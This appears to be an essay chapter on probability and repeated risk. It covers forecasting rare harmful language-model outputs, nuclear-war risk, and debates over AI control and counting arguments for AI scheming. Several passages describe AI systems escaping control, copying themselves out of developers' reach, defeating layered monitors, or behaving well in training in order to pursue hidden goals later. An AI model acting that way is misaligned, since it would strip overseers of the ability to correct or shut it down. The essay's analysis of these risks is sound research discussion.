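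These attempts also differed from those in *Large Language Monkeys* because within each one Astra could work for days, test its reasoning in Lean and revise what failed. Feedback therefore guided much of the search, and only the repetition of whole attempts was blind. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that successful attempts at the same problem had used different arguments, with three among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

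By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. At least twelve problems outside Astra's five therefore had solutions that somebody could find within two months, so 172 failures by one model in one kind of set-up were weak evidence of what another system could do. We can't calculate p from published solutions either, because we don't know how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not".

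### Rare harmful answers

The same arithmetic applies to outputs nobody wants the model to produce. If a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number is one a day, and there is a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and sees no failures can conclude only that the average chance is probably below 0.3%. A rate just below that would still produce nearly three million failures over a billion queries. Each harmful answer goes straight to the person who asked, so nobody has to search through the outputs to find it.

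Waiting for failures to appear in a test is therefore a poor way to estimate p when it is small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead use the probabilities that the model calculates for each token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a particular harmful sentence gives the exact chance that a query will produce it, even if that chance is far too small for the sentence ever to appear in a test. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*.

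Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, so the risk comes mainly from the worst few. To forecast the worst query among many thousands, Jones and colleagues look at how quickly the worst cases get worse as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ A n^(−c),

where A and c are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, make this form plausible but don't guarantee it.

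For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula assumes that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. It therefore predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the harmful sentence about once in 2,400 attempts, a far higher rate than that of any query in the test.

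Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, extrapolating by up to three orders of magnitude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all combinations of sizes and models. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average difference between forecast and truth was still under two percentage points, so many of the probabilities must have been tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

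They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions in which one option was for the model to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the background instructions that tell a model what sort of assistant to be, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose the bad option under whichever instructions made that choice most likely. The average error was five percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice. They acknowledge that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

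The exact chance that a model will produce one particular sentence is also only a stand-in for the chance of harm, since the model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling to estimate the chance that the model would give the information in any wording. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

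The method has two larger weaknesses. It depends on ten queries, so an unlucky test set can skew the forecast. It also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to the billions models receive every day spans at least six orders of magnitude, twice as many as Jones and colleagues tried. They expect the line to continue but lacked the resources to check.

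In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a given query produces any harmful answer, however worded. They first measured this by brute force, putting 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse, and sampling 10,000 answers to each. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful.

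| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model gives its likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

As with reinforcement learning, the number of attempts can change which model does better. Qwen2.5-7B complied with more of the requests than Llama-3.1-8B when there were few samples, but with fewer requests after about 1,000 samples.

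These figures are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. If it mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers. A few false alarms matter for the estimate of p itself only when the true p is about as small as the false-alarm rate, or smaller.

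To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. If a monkey types six characters on a typewriter with 50 equally likely keys, the chance of "banana" is one in 15.6 billion, so estimating it by counting successes would take many billions of six-character blocks. On a biased typewriter that types b, a and n one time in ten each, the chance is one in a million. That is 15,625 times the chance on the unbiased typewriter, so each "banana" counts as 1/15,625 of a success. Ten million blocks give about ten copies, which together count as 0.00064 of a success, and dividing by ten million gives the original chance of one in 15.6 billion.

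For a language model, the equivalent of the biased typewriter is an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often. Researchers sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This gives an estimate of how often the original gives harmful answers, which is correct on average as long as the copy can produce everything the original can. But if the copy rarely produces a harmful answer that the original gives much more often, most samples will miss that answer, and the few that include it will have very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore choose among several altered copies to keep this kind of error small.

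This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Most estimates from 1,000 samples agreed closely with the brute-force results. However, that comparison can't confirm much smaller probabilities. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none, and if it is one in a million, that chance rises to 99%.

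A more serious difficulty is that p depends on the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another. They therefore estimate p for many queries and, like Jones and colleagues, use extreme value theory to predict the average and worst cases among untested queries. Both methods treat those queries as random draws from a fixed pool. A person who changes a request after each refusal uses what earlier attempts revealed, and may find the bad cases much sooner than random draws would.

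## Nuclear war and AI failure as risks repeated every year

A developer can estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers by asking it thousands of questions. Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war that way, because there is only one world and each year counts as a single attempt. Some people still apply the infinite-monkey argument to it, and conclude that a disaster with a small chance each year must happen eventually.

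Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for helping invent public-key cryptography, made this argument in the 1980s. His *Nuclear War* compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who spins a six-chambered revolver and pulls the trigger once a day will last six days on average. With 600 chambers, he will last 600 days on average and has only a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but he will still die if he keeps playing. Hellman counts every small war, computer error and stray missile as a pull of the trigger. American warning systems alone produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Over a century, he writes, such small probabilities make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

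### From past crises to a yearly risk

In 2008 Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of deterrence. He considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, and divided it into four steps. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), he explains where the numbers came from.

| Step | Basis | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three such events in 50 years | 6% a year |
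| It leads to a major crisis | One of the three did | 1/3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | Recollections of people involved in 1962 | 10% to 50% |
| A full-scale nuclear war follows | Judgement | 10% to 50% |

Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start.

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; Ronald Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba in the 1980s; and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. One crisis in 50 years is so little data that the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one crisis every 2,000 years to one every nine years.

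The third step is even less certain. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1%. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because the Americans did not know how much could go wrong. They used destroyers to force Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a member of one submarine's crew, the captain ordered his men to arm the torpedo before another officer calmed him down.

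In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman later estimated the total risk from all routes at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He reasoned that 10% must be too high, since deterrence had by then lasted 66 years without a nuclear war. He thought 0.1% must be too low, since it would mean present policies could continue for about 1,000 years, and he would expect fifteen crises like the one in 1962 in that time.

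The upper bound is solid. If the risk had been 10% every year, the chance of 66 years without war would have been about one in 1,000. But that chance is 51% at a yearly risk of 1% and 94% at 0.1%, so the absence of war is weak evidence for choosing between those two rates. The lower bound therefore depends on how dangerous a major crisis is. If each crisis has a one in three chance of ending in war, at least one of fifteen almost certainly will. If the chance is 1% per crisis, as Bundy estimated, the chance of war from all fifteen is only 14%.

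Hellman argues that near misses can be used to estimate the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened, and gives the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Its tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as other airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a tank. Analysts could have estimated the probability of the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft. For the last steps to nuclear war, Hellman suggests using war games and failures of conventional deterrence, such as the start of the First World War, but these resemble a nuclear crisis much less closely than one aircraft fire resembles another.

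### How far the estimates disagree

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models another route, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to war, and treats false alarms as random events with some average rate. The result depends on how often the two countries are in crisis, how often their warning systems raise false alarms and how leaders respond. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a web page that collects such estimates, gives the paper's range as 0.0001% to 7% a year. The page also points out that the top figure can't have held for the past 70 years, because the chance of war by now would have been 99%.

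A more recent survey asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, for the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports median estimates of 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. Spread over about twenty years, these are yearly risks of about 0.25% and 0.05%.

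The newest estimate, 2% a year, is also one of the highest. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross gave it in April 2026 in a Scientific American interview, *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*. He started from Cold War estimates of 1% and doubled them because arms control treaties have lapsed, more countries have or want nuclear weapons, and Russia is at war in Europe. He compared the risk to radioactive decay and said that it gave his interviewer's children a mean lifetime of about 35 years. The mean wait for a war at that risk is actually 50 years, and 35 years is the half-life, the time by which the chance of war reaches 50%.

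| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Risk over a century, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war through a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale war by any route | 0.33% to 3% | 28% to 95% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war through a false alarm | 0.0001% to 7% | 0.01% to 99.9% |
| Superforecasters | War killing at least 10 million | 0.05% | 5% |
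| Specialists in the same survey | War killing at least 10 million | 0.25% | 22% |
| Gross | Nuclear war | 2% | 87% |

The survey's figures are lower than Hellman's later estimate even though they include smaller wars. None of these numbers is a measurement. The differences between them matter a great deal for the risk over the next century, but not for Hellman's claim of inevitability, because any constant yearly risk above zero makes war certain eventually.

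### When the yearly risk changes

In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that the risk of nuclear war is not the same every year. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and campaigners have often compared each year to a coin toss. Nye objects that what happens on one toss can change the odds on the next. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962.

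This is true, but it doesn't refute Hellman, who agrees that the risk varies. He thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant figure because nobody knows when the next such month will come. If the risk rises and falls around a steady average, it still adds up without limit. As with the monkey, the attempts don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of success on each one stays above some fixed minimum greater than zero, whatever happened before.

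Disaster is inevitable unless the yearly risk keeps falling, fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. Nye quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of war is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the last, the total is 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 0.05, and the chance of war over all time is about 5%. The table compares this with other ways a 1% risk might change over time.

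| Yearly risk, starting at about 1% | Chance of war within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| Is 1/(100 + n) in year n | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 63% | 87% | 87% |
| Halves every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Halves every decade, but never goes below 0.01% | 18% | 25% | 100% |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% | 5% |

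For the fourth row, suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first ten years and halves every ten years after that. The expected number of wars is 10 × (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …) = 0.2, so the chance of at least one war is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If the risk declines smoothly instead of in steps, the chance is 14%.

If the annual risk of war starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of war over all time is only 2%. Nye reports that advocates of abolition say even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, but it doesn't need to reach zero for the total chance of war to stay low. In the second row, the risk also falls forever, but too slowly to prevent eventual war.

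The fifth row is closest to Hellman's position. He argues that even scrapping every nuclear weapon would not be enough, because people would still know how to build them and would face great pressure to do so in a war. That knowledge would keep the risk from falling below some minimum. But if the minimum is 0.01% a year, the average wait for a nuclear war is about 10,000 years, and a forecast that assumes fixed political conditions for that long is of little use. Hellman also thought people could avoid nuclear war by giving up "the mentality of war", so he considered it inevitable only if they did not.

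A single reform lowers the yearly risk once, but the risk doesn't keep falling afterward. According to *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the surveyed specialists thought that fail-safe reviews, in which nuclear states look for ways an accidental launch could happen, would cut the risk by 20%, while superforecasters thought 10%. If the risk is 0.25% a year, as the specialists estimated, a 20% cut lengthens the average wait from 400 years to 500. Barrett and colleagues found in their model that moving submarines farther away and lowering alert levels part of the time would also help, but they wanted to check first whether these steps would make deliberate war more likely.

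The risk can also rise. Hellman (2022) estimated in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and once a year since. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Whether such pressures outweigh the reforms is a political question that probability theory cannot answer.

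### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a similar argument about AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and that partial control is probably not enough in most cases. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with a remark he made in 2024. He said that AI software keeps learning and rewriting its own code, so its developers are promising a "perpetual safety device" that would guarantee every new version is as safe as the last. He compared such a device to a perpetual motion machine.

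The comparison is too strong. Physics forbids a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in, even for a minute, but no known law prevents an AI system from staying under control for a minute, or for a century. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall down either, but engineers can make the chance acceptably small.

Without the analogy, Yampolskiy's argument has the same form as Hellman's, but the risk recurs with each new version of an AI system instead of each year. If each version has a 0.1% chance of escaping control for good, the chance that at least one of 1,000 versions does so is 63%. A system that rewrote itself every hour would reach 1,000 versions in about six weeks.

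The words "for good" matter because people can correct most errors. A wrong answer or a crashed program does not stop anyone from fixing the next one. An error is irrecoverable if it removes the ability to correct later errors, for example if a system copies itself to computers its developers can't reach and they can no longer shut it down. If one error in a million is irrecoverable, the relevant p is a million times smaller than the error rate. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligent system would make a much larger share of errors permanent, because it could exploit them before anyone reacted. That is plausible, but nobody has such a system, so nobody can measure the share.

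Errors that people survive can also lower the risk if developers find and fix the cause, as burst tyres could have done for Concorde. Suppose the risk per version starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current value with each new version. The chance of ever losing control is then about 10%. If the risk instead rises by 1% each time, because the systems' capabilities grow faster than their overseers learn, the chance passes 50% after about 210 versions, compared with 693 at a constant risk.

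Versions are also unlikely to fail independently, since each inherits much of its design from the last. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it will never fail, and otherwise has a 0.2% chance of failing with each version. The first version has a 0.1% chance of failing, as before, but the chance that any version ever fails is only 50%. A long run without failures would then be evidence that the design is sound, though weaker evidence if later versions had new capabilities.

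*Designing for perpetual control* also asks whether only a tiny fraction of the ways in which a perpetual learning machine could modify itself are safe. A tiny fraction would make safety improbable only if the machine changed at random, without developers or the machine itself favouring safe changes. A reader replies in the comments that humanity is a perpetual learning machine too, so the same logic applies. If the argument shows that every system that keeps changing itself will eventually destroy itself, we are doomed with or without AI, and should ask which course carries the lower risk. This reply won't reassure anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because the same reader thinks humans can't control much more intelligent systems for long.

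### Layers of protection

Engineers who accept that every component will sometimes fail add others to catch the failures. Hellman illustrates this with two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island, a containment vessel held in the radioactivity after the reactor failed, and nobody died immediately. Chernobyl had no such vessel, and the explosion and radiation sickness killed about 30 people within a few months.

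Defenders of layered safeguards for AI can answer Yampolskiy in the same way, since no single layer has to be perfect. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year, and that training, monitoring and restricted access each fail to stop 1% of the errors that reach them. If the layers fail independently, one error in a million gets past all three, and the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1%. But if one error in 1,000 gets through a weakness that all three share, the yearly risk is about 63%, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. The layers could share a weakness if the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors. All three are also more likely to fail together if the system is looking for a way past them, because it can then choose actions that defeat them all.

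Adding layers can also make the yearly risk fall fast enough that disaster is not inevitable. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, the number of dangerous errors doubles every year, and each year developers add an independent layer that stops 90% of the errors that get through the others. Each year's risk is then a fifth of the previous year's, and the chance of disaster over all time is about 1.2%. But if one error in a billion always gets through, no matter how many layers there are, the risk stops falling after several years and then doubles annually with the number of errors.

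## Random draws from the space of minds and plans

How much Yampolskiy's argument should worry us depends on how likely each new version of an AI system is to escape control. Some writers on AI have tried to judge such dangers with counting arguments about all the minds people could build or all the plans a machine could follow.

### A map of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a map of all possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot on it because we share one brain design. A region around the dot holds minds that we would still recognise as people, and a wider region around that holds everything those minds might grow into. The rest of the map holds artificial intelligences stranger than any of these, and Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might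 have less in common than a person and a petunia.

A trillion bits can specify 2^(10^12) different mind designs, a number with about 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky argued that a claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. He concluded only that we shouldn't assume that every mind must do a certain thing, or that no mind would.

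So far this concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a particular kind. Most strings of a trillion bits would not describe a working mind. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equated minds with software and argued that there are infinitely many of them. That makes it even harder to say what share of minds are of a given kind, because no probability distribution can give infinitely many programs the same nonzero probability.

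Gyges argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues later used the map as a counting argument. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing we consider worthwhile. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares called a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges replies that nobody draws minds at random. The nearest thing to such a draw is an untrained neural network with random weights, which outputs noise. Gyges compares it to a Boltzmann brain, which is possible but irrelevant to engineers. Developers start from human writing and earlier systems, which they can study before taking the next step.

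Gyges is right about how developers work, but Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about minds that have already been through training. According to a Q&A about their book, there are many ways to perform well in training. Their argument therefore depends on the share of successful training runs that end in a mind with the wrong preferences. Gyges accepts that careless developers could reach a disastrous result, and denies only that the size of the space makes one nearly certain.

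### Measuring a target in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky used the size of a space for a different purpose, to measure how well something steers. Rank all possible outcomes from best to worst by the preferences of whatever is doing the steering. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The *optimisation power*, in bits, is

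−log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

If someone wants the word "banana" from a typewriter with 50 keys, the exact word scores log₂(50⁶), or 33.9 bits. A version with one wrong letter scores 25.7 bits, since 295 strings are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the share of strings that qualify. A blind search needs about 2^b attempts on average to hit a target of b bits, so a million random attempts can be expected to reach about 20 bits.

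Several early readers objected that the measure leaves out effort. The Weasel program's 28-character line scores 133 bits whether cumulative selection produced it in a hundred rounds or a monkey typed it by chance. The economist Robin Hanson noted that wealth and power also let people achieve improbable goals. Yudkowsky answered that by intelligence he meant the efficient use of resources to hit small targets in many fields, not the number of bits in a single field.

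Yudkowsky also took a high score as evidence that something had steered the outcome. This resembles Dembski's inference from improbable patterns to a designer, although Yudkowsky's optimisers include natural selection. One reader objected that a high score can instead be evidence against an optimiser. Suppose every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence that none is present, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. To weigh the evidence, we need to know how likely the outcome is both with and without an optimiser.

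The count also needs a starting distribution. Yudkowsky allowed for this by letting outcomes have different weights. When people apply the idea to dangerous plans, they dispute the choice of weights.

### A random plan that works

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, imagined drawing a plan at random from all possible plans in some formal language, with weights that depend on length. He supposed we know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhuman technological goal, such as whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software). He claimed that pressing a button to execute such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

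He argues that achieving something so difficult requires developing knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also includes gathering resources and removing threats. Humans depend on food, water and air that the plan could use for other purposes, and they might interfere, for instance by building a rival AI.

Bensinger's random draw differs from a monkey's because he draws only from plans that succeed. Suppose one plan in 10^100 achieves brain emulation and kills everyone, while one in 10^102 achieves it harmlessly. A monkey typing plans would almost certainly never produce either. But if we discard every failure, about 99% of the remaining plans are lethal. The size of the search space cancels out, so only the ratio of lethal to harmless successes matters. Bensinger's argument therefore holds even though random typing would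 almost certainly never produce a working plan.

The ratio of harmless to lethal plans in a random draw depends on how the plans are weighted. Suppose each additional bit of length halves a plan's weight, as in algorithmic probability. If a harmless plan needs 20 more bits than a lethal one, perhaps to specify what it must avoid, it has about a millionth of the weight. If the draw were instead from plans that cautious engineers would write, nearly every plan might include those 20 bits.

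Bensinger thought machine learning was on course to produce plans more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he added in a footnote that neither was a particularly good approximation. Alex Turner objects to drawing conclusions about AI systems from claims about plans. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), he separates two claims. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals an AI might have would give it reason to do similar things, such as seek power. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence", because it is about most successful plans for a single goal.

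Turner argues that both claims need assumptions about how an AI chooses. He gives the example of a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. He can't eat both within the next minute, but the building doesn't determine which door he takes. Similarly, the world may make safe plans rarer or less likely to succeed, so that an AI that rejected every dangerous plan would fail more often. Whether it rejected them anyway would depend on how it had been built. Turner allows that a weaker claim may be true, namely that training an AI hard for success would by default make it choose dangerous plans because there are so many of them.

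A commenter answered him with the example of two containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who simply closes the door will find the molecules split almost evenly. With a billion molecules, the chance that more than 55% are in the left container is about 10^(−2.2 million). Someone could in principle track the molecules and work the door fast enough to trap more of them on one side. But "nearly all arrangements are even" is a good explanation of why an ordinary person closing an ordinary door won't do this. The commenter thought Turner's argument did not settle whether AI is similar.

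The gas example works because a person closing the door pays no attention to the molecules. AI developers look at what their systems produce and train them on it, so their choice depends on the result. But they can select only for differences they can detect, and a plan for brain emulation might contain dangers that no one less capable than the system that wrote it could detect.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the other premise, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Many goals may make some additional power useful without making it worth disempowering humanity.

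### Ten to the 270 conversations

People have also used the size of a space to argue that AI will not become capable enough to be dangerous. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing would be enough. To illustrate this, they estimated that about 10^270 situations can arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. A conversation with one word per second and two options for each word could go 2^900 ways, which is close to their figure. No training set could contain more than a negligible share of these possibilities.

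Gyges treats this as another counting argument and answers that nearly all those conversations are nonsense, and that the sensible ones resemble one another. A phone's autocorrect also has far more possible inputs than anyone could check, yet it does much better than chance.

Besides the count, the formal proof relies on an argument by van Rooij and colleagues that a fast method of learning human-like behaviour from examples would also give a fast solution to problems that computer scientists believe have none. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later in 2024 that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. It may be impossible to learn every describable pattern of behaviour, yet feasible to learn the patterns people actually show. He argued that repairing the proof would require a precise definition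 of "human-like" and an account of which patterns a given learning system can learn easily.

The success of chatbots shows that a machine can learn to hold a conversation even though there are 10^270 possible ones. It doesn't refute the theorem, since van Rooij and colleagues regard existing systems as decoys that only seem human-like. As with the No Free Lunch theorems, a result about all possible problems doesn't necessarily apply to the ones we have.

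### Networks that add

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar objection to arguments that AI is dangerous. Their February 2024 essay for AI Optimists, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked the reasoning in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later.

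In Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it pursue that goal later. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore score well, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. In his weaker "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid them. Carlsmith prefers the hazy argument, though he admits that it is "not especially principled".

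Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible tables of answers. The network in their example learned from 992 sums. About 10^430,096,561 tables get all of those right, with any answers elsewhere. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these tables with over half of the remaining answers correct was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly 10^(−185 million). By the counting argument, the network should have failed on nearly every new sum, but it learned to add.

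A team led by Tom Goldstein found neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. In one experiment, many of these bad networks lay close to the path of ordinary training, which ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data. The standard training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. It is evidently more likely to reach some of the functions that fit the data than others.

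Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. A die lands on each face equally often because people make dice to do that. If we applied the rule to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to end up balanced on a corner quite often. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Because the failure of the counting argument only leaves that chance unknown, their estimate also relies on claims about what is easy for neural networks to learn, for example that scheming needs long chains of reasoning.

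### What to count

Critics replied that the essay counted the wrong things. Training sets a network's weights, which are more like a program than a table of answers, and many programs can give the same answers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on the essay that counting programs correctly predicts that networks will generalise. He credits the point to Evan Hubinger, who has also written about scheming.

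In the addition example, suppose a program has 20,000 bits and a rule for adding takes up 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 can be anything, so 2^19,000 programs add correctly. A program that memorises 992 sums instead must store about 14,200 bits of answers, which leaves only 5,800 free.

| What we count | Ways to add correctly | Ways to memorise 992 sums |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tables of answers | 1 | 10^430,096,561 |
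| Programs of 20,000 bits | 10^5,720 | 10^1,746 |

Counting tables gives overwhelming odds against addition, while counting programs gives odds of about 10^3,974 to one in its favour. The program and rule sizes are invented, but any rule much shorter than the stored answers would give a similar result.

Byrnes then applies the count to goals. A program that pursues helpfulness must specify helpfulness, while one that pursues whatever is stored in a certain part of its memory can leave that part blank. The second program takes less to describe, and nearly all the goals that could fill the blank would be bad for us. But deception also takes up space, since a deceptive program must keep track of both the truth and its story. Byrnes answers that any AI powerful enough to worry about will already be able to deceive and plan ahead, so these abilities add little to the program's length.

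Belrose and Pope dispute the assumption in Byrnes's count that one could swap a system's goal while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They argue that training rarely produces a separate part for the goal, because keeping a system ready for every possible goal is wasteful when it needs only a few. On their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different circumstances, and a goal is our summary of its behaviour. If so, the network has no separate part that a random goal could fill. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if deliberate scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, and he isn't sure how well the idea of a scheming agent fits current language models.

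The dispute continued in comments written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. One commenter cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the AI learned to go right instead, ignoring the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training games fixed this. Countless strange rules would fit the altered games too, but the AI learned the intended one. Byrnes replied that such a simple system could not scheme. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, for as long as it believed it was in training, so moving the coin would not reveal its goal.

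*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on the choice of what to count. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The problem is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, it is 1/3.
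- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally likely, and the word "random" doesn't specify which method to use. The post argues that "a random goal" is ambiguous in the same way.

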